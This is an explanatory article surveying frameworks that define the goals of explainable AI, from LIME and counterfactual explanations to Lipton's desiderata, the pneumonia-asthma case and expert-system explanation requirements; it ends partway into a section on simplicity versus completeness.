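# Frameworks that define the goals of explainable AI, and how they differ

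## Explainable AI and the question of what it is for

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make an AI system's workings or outputs understandable to people. The field drew wide interest from about 2017, as machine learning spread into medicine, lending and criminal justice. Most XAI researchers would accept that description, but they disagree about what people should be able to do with that understanding. Some want users to rely on a system only when it is right. Others want to catch unfair decisions, or to give refused applicants grounds for an appeal.

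Researchers also disagree about vocabulary. Interpretability usually means how well a person can understand a model, and many authors use it interchangeably with explainability. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) object to using the terms as synonyms. They treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active one, covering the steps a model takes to clarify how it functions.

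### Models, black boxes and a refused loan

A model in machine learning is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk of default. Programmers choose its general form but do not write its rules. In a process called training, a learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a public dataset of such cases from the credit-scoring company FICO. It contains about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit, with 23 features of each, and records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

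Suppose a bank trains a large neural network on records like these and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is too high. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks for a loan, and the bank says no. The bank could print out every parameter of the network, possibly millions of them, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer would understand why. Researchers call such a model a black box.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates two senses of "black box": a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The bank's network is opaque even to its builders, so publishing it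 would not make it understandable. Similarly, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, how and why today's general-purpose models come to behave in certain ways is often hard to predict, "even for developers".

A transparent model is one that a person can understand directly. Rudin's example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

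Lending also has transparent models, including one by Chen and colleagues that works like a points table. One of its features, an external risk estimate, has thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and an applicant collects risk points for each threshold that the estimate falls below. Someone with an estimate of 33 falls below all four and collects 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. After a fixed deduction of 1.094, the total is 1.799. The model adds up such points within groups of related features and then combines the groups into one overall risk, so a patient reader can retrace the whole calculation. An earlier paper by the same group, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), reports that the model is as accurate as neural networks.

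A model's size and its reader both affect how easy it is to understand. A person can't work through a rule list with hundreds of entries in their head, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that even a simple linear model may need further explanation for people without training.

A bank that keeps its black box can instead use a separate method to explain the finished model, which is called post-hoc explanation. Rudin's main objection concerns fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model does. No explanation can match the model perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

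A simplified model used as an explanation can also match the original model's predictions but give different reasons for them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data that Rudin discusses, so a simplified model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which would give a defendant a false account of the calculation. Chen and colleagues give a milder case from consumer credit. A scoring agency can praise a customer for using little credit and, in the same set of notices, warn that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky, which leaves it unclear whether the customer should open more accounts.

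People usually accept black-box models for their accuracy. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and the credit model above is decent evidence for that view in lending. It is weak evidence about images or free text, where deep networks have had large advantages and interpretability is harder even to define.

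### Two explanations of the same refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a function can be hopelessly complicated as a whole and still be nearly straight close to a single point. To explain the refusal, LIME generates many altered copies of the application, runs each copy through the bank's network and records the predicted risk. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives copies close to the original more influence on the fit. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

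$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the outputs of $f$ on the altered copies, each weighted by its closeness $\pi_x$ to the original. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, for instance the number of features in the sum. The loan officer might get a list in which low income and a short credit history count towards refusal and a clean payment record counts against it. Because LIME uses only a model's outputs, it works on any model.

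If the network's behaviour is highly nonlinear even for applicants very similar to this one, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The method also generates its copies at random, so a second run uses different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The bank might therefore get different main reasons for the same refusal from two runs.

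The other explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's general form, the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had taken the values $v_1', v_2', \ldots$ while everything else stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Several such explanations can hold for the same refusal, and Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give several different ones, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change.

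A counterfactual gives the applicant one change that would have been enough to alter the decision, without describing the model's inner workings or how income compares with the other factors. The LIME list shows the officer that income weighed heavily, but not how much more income would have been enough.

### What, to whom, how and why

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of the disagreement in XAI to four questions that authors tend to answer together, often without stating the answers. Applied to the loan, they come out like this:

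| | LIME | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| What is explained | The model's predictions close to one case | The link between the model's input and its output |
| To whom | People who run the system or decide with its help, such as the loan officer | The person the decision affects, here the applicant |
| By what method | A simple approximation around the case | A statement of what would have changed the result |
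| For what goal | Judging whether to trust the model | Understanding the refusal, contesting it, or getting a different result later |

The answers can vary independently. Buchholz imagines an applicant with an interest in machine learning who asks both why the bank refused and how the system works inside, so the same audience wants two things explained. The goal can also change while everything else stays fixed, and this can change how useful the explanation is. If the bank recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the counterfactual shows that the model used £30,000, which gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. If the figure was right and the applicant wants to reapply next year, the same counterfactual amounts to advice to earn £15,000 more, and whether that advice is any good depends on what else changes along with the income. Buchholz reports an objection of this kind from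 Karimi and colleagues, who hold that counterfactuals ignore the causal relations in the world where the applicant has to act.

Definitions of "explanation" often omit the goal. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare four definitions from software engineering. All four mention understanding or interpretability, but only one includes a goal. Their own combined definition includes the goal alongside the target group and the context, but leaves it as a blank to fill in. For a smart coffee machine, their running example, the goal might be customer satisfaction or fewer production delays. The definition reminds authors to state a goal but doesn't narrow down which goals belong to XAI.

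Goals are also easy to confuse with qualities. A goal is what an explanation is supposed to achieve, while a quality is a feature of the explanation or the system, such as simplicity or fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly separate the two. Their goal is to help someone decide whether to trust a model, and the qualities they require are that explanations be interpretable and faithful to the model near the case being explained. One of their tests involved a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's word lists gave high weight to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The lists were short and readable, but they were useful because they showed that the classifier shouldn't be trusted.

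An explanation can have desirable qualities and still fail to meet its goal. A brief and perfectly faithful list of reasons may leave a refused applicant with no idea what to do next. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework that its authors tried out on heatmaps over medical images, reflects this difference by having evaluators check consistency, plausibility and fidelity before usefulness. Its authors know of no clear consensus on what makes an explanation "good" or "useful".

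### DARPA's definition and the complaint of 2019

An early and much-discussed statement of what XAI is for came from DARPA, the US Department of Defense agency that funds research. DARPA called for proposals in 2016 and launched its XAI programme in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the techniques should enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. "Appropriately" here refers to what other authors call calibrated trust, where people rely on a system when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. An explanation that only made users more confident would fail by that standard.

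The definition is also meant for a particular kind of person. Gunning and Aha describe an end user who depends on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page refers to "future warfighters". In the loan example, this user is the bank officer. The definition fits the applicant poorly, because the applicant doesn't manage the system and has little use for calibrated trust in it. It fits a regulator looking for discrimination no better.

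Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from this definition but find it incomplete, because it covers understanding and trust but leaves out other purposes that motivate the research, such as fairness and the search for causes. Their replacement adds the audience, defining an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition is more general but doesn't name any purposes. They say it assumes them implicitly, and they list nine goals separately.

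Before giving that list, they remark that almost none of the papers they reviewed fully agree on the goals an explainable model should meet, and that few works have tried to define those goals conceptually. They give no counts for either claim, so both are judgements based on wide reading of the literature up to 2019. The disagreement has continued since then. The 2025 survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* still finds that studies approach explainability with different goals, and Leue and colleagues note that researchers differ over the objectives an explanation should pursue.

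In describing the scarcity, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite four works: Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, *Explaining Explanations* by Gilpin and co-authors, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* by Doran and co-authors, and a paper by Holzinger and co-authors on what explainable AI for medicine would require. These would be about 1% of the roughly 400 contributions, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues never say that they found no others.

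## Goals drawn from what accuracy fails to measure

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the oldest of those four works, derives the goals from the reasons people give for wanting an interpretable model. Many researchers at the time called their models interpretable without saying what they meant or what purpose interpretability served, and Lipton wanted to settle the purpose before proposing definitions. The paper mainly covers supervised learning, which is how the bank's model was trained.

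Developers normally judge such a model on cases that they kept out of its training. Its accuracy on $n$ of these test cases, for instance, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for case $i$, $y_i$ is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Anyone with the predictions and outcomes can compute this score for any supervised model, however opaque. Lipton infers that people who have the score and still ask for an interpretation want something the score leaves out. On this account, the demand for interpretation arises when the formal objective, predicting well on test data, doesn't match the real consequences of using the model.

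What a model is optimized for can differ from what people want from it because some objectives are hard to express as a number. A hiring algorithm should account for productivity, ethics and legality, but developers typically can't optimize ethics or legality directly. The two can also differ because the model is used in conditions unlike those that produced its training data.

It is reasonable to infer a hidden objective from a demand for explanations, but the inference can be wrong. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, names curiosity as a primary reason why people ask for explanations, and a curious person may have no unmet objective. Lipton also collected the reasons from other researchers' papers rather than interviewing loan officers or patients, so the list reflects what researchers believed people needed.

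### Lipton's five desiderata

Lipton calls the goals desiderata and finds five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust has at least three possible meanings. It might be confidence that a model will perform well, but then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. It might be the ease some people feel with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no other use. Or it might be confidence that the model will do well on the real objective where that differs from the training objective. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a city decide where to send police. Someone might trust its forecasts but not trust it to account for racial bias in its data or for its own effect on over-policing in some neighbourhoods.

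XAI has an obvious purpose only when the goal is confidence about the real objective. Feelings of trust are easier to produce and can be harmful. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a psychological study of how people rely on AI, cites evidence that explanations can make users more confident without making their judgements more accurate.

Lipton adds a related sense of trust, being comfortable handing control to a model. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, each misjudging 10 loan applications in 100. Model A fails on applications that the bank's officers would also misjudge, so the bank loses no accuracy by letting it decide alone. Model B fails on applications that the officers would have judged correctly, so the bank has a reason to keep them involved.

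Lipton uses "causality" to mean the goal of learning how the world works. Supervised models learn associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and researchers hope that interpreting the models will suggest hypotheses. An unobserved cause might produce both associated variables, so scientists still have to test the hypotheses by experiment.

Transferability is a model's ability to work under unfamiliar conditions. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test cases, so the two sets are alike. Real conditions change, sometimes because people respond to the model. For example, a borrower can raise their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

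Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and uses the model for advice. Lipton compares this to a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own. A diagnostic model can be informative by pointing a doctor to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about its inner workings.

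The last desideratum covers cases such as courts' risk scores, where high accuracy offers little assurance that a score doesn't discriminate by race. Lipton also discusses people's ability to contest decisions. People can contest a decision only if its explanation makes claims that could turn out to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they do. Lipton found that little published work on interpretability addressed contestability.

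Later surveys reuse and extend these headings. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) includes causality and fair decisions, and adds the ability of experts to adjust a model using their knowledge of the field.

### The pneumonia model

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows that a model can score well and still have a dangerous flaw. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor,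 so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

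The models were therefore answering a different question from the one the hospital needed to ask:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{usual care})\quad\text{versus}\quad P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{care at home})$$

Here $x$ stands for the patient's features. For someone with asthma, usual care meant intensive care, so a low estimate of the first probability was correct but gave no reassurance about the second. More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. A trial that sent some asthma patients home at random would have exposed it, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

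The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in them. The team could have tried repairs such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but it rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

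The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct the error by changing one weight. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), a position paper on the aims of XAI, warns against the illusion that transparent models are automatically correct and free of bias. The logistic regression model was transparent, but it was still wrong and biased until someone inspected it.

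About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They used a newer kind of transparent model:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The outcome $y$ is death or survival, $g$ converts the probability of death into a risk score, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less transparent method.

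The model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed this. If they are right, the original team had good reason to worry about undiscovered flaws.

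Lipton uses the case to illustrate transferability, because hospitals that relied on the model would stop giving asthma patients the treatment that made its predictions true. The case also involves causality, since asthma did not cause the lower risk, and trust in its useful sense, since the model scored well on the test but would have failed at the real objective. It involves informativeness too, because doctors could combine the readable rule with what they knew about asthma and intensive care. Fairness applies less clearly, though the harm would have fallen on an identifiable group. Because one flaw in one model involves at least four of the five desiderata, they are poor categories for sorting cases.

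### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formalized a problem. Something that matters is missing from the objective, the inputs, the constraints or some other part of the formal description.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason about it. Similarly, a bank might put an applicant's risk of default at 20%, give or take five percentage points, and narrow the range by collecting more data. But the bank's problem is incomplete if nobody there has worked out what would make a refusal discriminatory, and more loan records won't answer that question.

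Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios in which a formal description is incomplete:

- Scientific understanding: researchers want knowledge but have no complete way of stating what knowledge is, so they ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
- Safety: engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and so can't test them all.
- Ethics: a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. Even developers who protect particular groups may miss a bias they never considered, as happened with gender bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language software uses.
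- Mismatched objectives: a system may optimize a stand-in for the real goal, for example cholesterol control without regard to whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Multi-objective trade-offs: two well-defined objectives, such as privacy and prediction quality, may compete in ways that nobody fully understands, so that people have to decide case by case.

Lipton treats a mismatch between objectives as common to all demands for interpretability, whereas here it is one of five scenarios. The trade-off scenario fits the theory least well, because both objectives are fully specified and people just don't know how much of one they must give up for the other. A graph of prediction quality at different levels of privacy might help them more than an explanation of any single prediction.

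The account also implies that some systems don't need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt a system if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in enough real applications, to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance can kill people, so it can qualify only under the second condition. The pneumonia networks didn't meet that condition, because their high scores came from historical data and nobody had used them to decide who should go home. The ad server is a more doubtful example if the ads are for jobs or loans, since a biased system could affect people's prospects.

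Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one of several ways to make the effects of incompleteness visible. An explanation alone doesn't supply the missing information. In the pneumonia project, the rule revealed a strange pattern, and the doctors had to add the missing fact about intensive care.

### Two lists of four purposes

Other papers list the purposes of explainability without a theory of where those purposes come from. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Understanding, Visualizing and Interpreting Deep Learning Models* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives four reasons for explainability: to verify a system, improve it, learn from it and comply with legislation.

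They use the pneumonia case to illustrate verification, and again under improvement as an example of bias that is easier to detect in an interpretable model. They say that blind use of the model would have increased deaths from pneumonia, a stronger claim than that of Caruana and colleagues, who say only that it would have put some patients at risk. Improvement also includes choosing between models, because two models can classify equally well while relying on very different features.

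Samek and colleagues' example of learning from a system is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A Go expert said no human would play it. Samek and colleagues believe that professionals have since adopted the program's new strategies. But anyone watching the game could see the move, and they acknowledge that the reasons for it were unclear at the time. The case shows that people can learn from a system's outputs, but it is weak evidence that they need explanations to do so.

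Compliance covers legal responsibility for wrong decisions and the concerns of people such as the refused loan applicant, who may want to know the reasons. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, a healthcare study, finds that the four purposes cover most of the user needs that earlier authors had identified.

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, have a similar list: explain to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. As Vilone and Longo (2020) summarize it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review*, explaining to justify makes decisions more justifiable, and explaining to control helps people debug a model and find potential flaws. Explaining to improve serves accuracy and efficiency, and explaining to discover helps people extract new knowledge. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) repeats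 the list almost unchanged. Much of the list reflects engineers' concerns. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* classes control, performance and discovery as engineering goals, and trust, protection against bias and regulation as governance goals.

The table matches the four lists by meaning. The matching is approximate, and some entries appear twice.

| Purpose | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Samek and colleagues | Adadi and Berrada |
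|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system will work in real use | Trust, transferability | Safety, mismatched objectives | Verification | Control |
| Making the system better | – | – | Improvement | Improve |
| Learning about the world | Causality | Scientific understanding | Learning | Discover |
| Detecting unfair decisions | Fair and ethical decisions | Ethics | Improvement, where it means finding bias | Justify |
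| Answering to affected people or the law | Fair and ethical decisions | – | Compliance | Justify |
| Helping a person decide a case | Informativeness | – | – | – |
| Balancing competing objectives | – | Multi-objective trade-offs | – | – |

All four lists include checking the system and learning about the world. Only Lipton's list has a separate entry for helping someone decide a case, although this is what a loan officer or an intelligence analyst would mostly want from an explanation.

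Frameworks use the word "causality" for different goals. For Lipton, it means finding hypotheses about the world, such as that low income leads people to default. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as a property of a system: if the model predicts that a change will alter the output, the same change should have that effect in reality. A bank could check this by seeing whether people whose incomes rise default less often. Vilone and Longo use causality for the link between a model's inputs and its predictions, such as a low income making the network refuse a loan. An explanation could establish this link perfectly even if the model is wrong about why people default.

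The meaning of trust varies in the same way. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that trusted systems "have the confidence of human users". This is closer to Lipton's feeling of ease than to well-founded confidence that a system will meet its real objective, since users can have confidence in a system that doesn't deserve it.

People describing the same list interpret "justify" differently. Vilone and Longo take Adadi and Berrada to mean making decisions more justifiable, while Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, take them to mean giving justifications that make sure bias has not produced unfair decisions. These aims can conflict. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes normative reasons, which support a decision, from motivating reasons, which produced it. Suppose the bank's network refuses someone because of their postcode, and the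 bank defends the refusal by citing their high debts. The debts might be a good normative reason for refusing, but an auditor looking for bias needs to know about the postcode.

### When a goal can be measured

These lists give reasons for wanting explanations but little guidance on judging whether an explanation has succeeded. Lipton asks that post-hoc methods have a clear objective and evidence of achieving it, and warns that methods tuned to people's subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading explanations. But none of the desiderata comes with a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim go further by proposing three levels of evaluation, from experiments on real tasks to formal proxies without human participants.

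If a goal is on the list because nobody can specify it completely, nobody can write a complete test for it either. The readable rules helped the pneumonia team find one flaw, but the team had no way of knowing how many were left.

*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* discusses a proposal that the requirements for explainability depend on why it is demanded. A doctor who needs to justify a treatment to a patient may accept a simplified account, whereas someone checking a model for discrimination needs one with high fidelity to the model. Knowing the reason helps narrow the choice of explanation, but it doesn't establish that a check for discrimination has found every problem.

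If goals come from what current measures miss, a goal should leave the list once somebody learns to measure it. Lipton accepts this for some problems, where richer performance measures could reduce the mismatch. Trust in the sense of expected accuracy has already gone this way, because the test score covers it. Doshi-Velez and Kim report that researchers on fairness and privacy have formalized their criteria and made rigorous progress without interpretability. They cite work by Hardt, Price and Srebro, whose definition of equal opportunity, applied to loans, requires

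$$P(\text{approved}\mid\text{would repay, group A})=P(\text{approved}\mid\text{would repay, group B})$$

A bank with suitable records can estimate both sides without looking inside its model. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of earlier surveys, argues that because error measures can't ensure fairness, the demand for fairness often leads to a need for interpretable models. Ordinary accuracy measures can't ensure fairness, but that need doesn't necessarily follow when a bank can measure fairness directly. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and argues that the underlying goals don't need interpretability at all.

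Fairness still belongs partly on the list, because the equation protects only the groups that the bank thought to compare, and someone has to decide that equal opportunity is the right definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim keep ethics among their scenarios because of biases that nobody anticipated. Similarly, the hospital with the pneumonia model could in principle have measured how asthma patients fared at home, but only after someone had thought to ask about asthma. As measures improve, explanations become less necessary for checking known problems but remain useful for finding new ones.

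The prediction fails for goals that concern what people can do with an explanation. A bank could measure informativeness by checking whether loan officers make better decisions when they see the model's reasons. If they did, the bank would have grounds to keep showing them the reasons. Likewise, even if a bank proved that its model is accurate and satisfies every agreed measure of fairness, a refused applicant would still need an explanation to spot a wrongly recorded income.

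## Goals stated as qualities of the system or the explanation

Lipton's desiderata are what people hope to gain from understanding a model. Other authors state goals for the explanation or for the system that produces it. They want an explanation to be accurate, for instance, or short enough to follow. Developers can often check qualities like these without waiting to see what happens to patients or borrowers. But the qualities conflict, and listing them doesn't determine how much of each is enough.

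### Five requirements from expert systems

In *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, Hansen and Rieger trace this approach to expert systems, which reason with explicit rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, had about 200 rules in 1975 and 500 by 1983. Its developers thought it obvious that doctors would accept it only if it gave convincing explanations, so they built it to translate its rules into English and answer "why" and "how" questions.

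In 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who had both worked on explanation in expert systems, reviewed the field and listed five desiderata for explanations:

- Fidelity: the explanation reasonably represents what the system actually does.
- Understandability: users can follow it. This depends on its terminology and level of abstraction, on what the users already know, and on whether they can interact with it.
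- Sufficiency: it covers the system's function and terms in enough detail to justify the decision.
- Low construction overhead: providing explanations doesn't dominate the cost of building the system.
- Efficiency: explaining doesn't slow the system down significantly.

Recent lists rarely include construction overhead and efficiency, which concern the resources needed to produce explanations. These resources still matter for methods such as LIME, which repeats its whole procedure for every case.

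Fidelity often conflicts with understandability. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug and explained itself by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported that it had removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions" and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Both statements were accurate, but the first described only record keeping, and the second only implied that the program was about to lower the dose. Swartout thought describing such steps was more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

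The translated code also lacked the reasons behind the method. The program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium, but the code didn't contain the fact that calcium adds to the drug's effect on the heart's rhythm. The programmer needed that fact to write the rule, but the program could apply the rule without it. Even a perfectly faithful account of the program's steps therefore couldn't justify them. Swartout built a replacement, XPLAIN, which generated the dosing program from stored medical facts and principles and recorded how it derived each part, so it could look up the reasons later.

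In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the old program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and others asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. One user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady. Swartout did no formal analysis, so the trials can't show how common each question was, but they suggest that one explanation won't answer all of these questions.

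Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, accordingly treat explanation as a dialogue. They list nine requirements, including answering follow-up questions, offering an alternative explanation when the user doesn't understand, and adjusting to the user's knowledge and goals. For fidelity, they require the program to generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, because text written in advance can fall out of date as the program changes. This works for a program with an explicit store of rules and facts, which the bank's neural network lacks.

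Hansen and Rieger consider Lipton's desiderata closely related to fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, and place fairness under understandability. The match is approximate, because a clear and faithful explanation may show that a decision was unfair without making the decision fair.

Leue and colleagues take the same approach in their 2026 requirements for self-explaining systems. An explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, and must measurably help any representative of the target group. Both conditions are hard to meet. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a completely correct model of the context is a problem, because such models idealize the world. And if the target group is the bank's loan officers, an explanation fails if even one officer gains nothing from it.

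### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) classify whole systems. They began by studying how researchers use words related to explanation, searching the 2007–2016 proceedings of conferences on language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". Cognitive scientists used these terms markedly more often than researchers in the other fields. The search also identified words that were unusually frequent within 20 words of a match, such as "participant" and "task" in cognitive science, "features" and "examples" in language processing, and "methods" and "algorithms" in neural-network research.

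This is weak evidence about goals. Cognitive scientists set out to explain the mind, so they would use the word often whatever they thought about explainable machines. Doran and colleagues draw a modest conclusion, that researchers sometimes want to know how a system works and sometimes how it got from a particular input to an output. They then define three classes:

- An opaque system is a black box to its user, in either of Rudin's senses.
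- In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs. This is narrower than the usual meaning of interpretability, because it requires a transparent model.
- A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the two.

A comprehensible system can still be opaque. Suppose the bank's network printed "short credit history" and "high debts" beside a refusal. A loan officer could reason from those words to the decision without seeing the calculation. The more easily the officer could connect the words to the decision, the more comprehensible the system would be. But under the definition, the words don't have to match what the network used, so a comprehensible system could also be misleading.

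With interpretable and comprehensible systems, people still have to construct the explanation themselves, and analysts with different background knowledge may construct different ones. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous. They propose a fourth class, "truly explainable" systems, in which a reasoning engine combines the symbols with stored knowledge about the subject to produce the explanation. For the loan, the symbols might be "low income" and "three existing loans", and the stored knowledge might include the fact that repaying three loans takes up much of a low income. The engine could then deduce that the applicant would struggle to repay a fourth.

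That would be a complete argument, but it might not be why the network refused. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem. A system can produce a reasonable description while making its decisions by unreasonable rules, and a test that checks only whether the description is reasonable will miss this. Automating the reasoning removes the variation between analysts but does not ensure that the explanation is faithful to the network.

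Doran and colleagues treat trust, safety and fairness separately, as external traits that depend on the user as well as the machine. Two loan officers may trust the same system to different degrees because one has seen a similar system fail, which is a good reason not to promise trust as a feature of the software. Judging safety or fairness requires understanding society's standards and being able to reason about what the system shows. However, the claim that fairness depends on the user goes too far, since a measure such as equal opportunity gives the same figures whoever reads them.

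### Simplicity against completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability means describing a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, in vocabulary meaningful to that person. Completeness means describing the system's operation accurately, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Gilpin and colleagues call a system "explainable" only if it achieves both.

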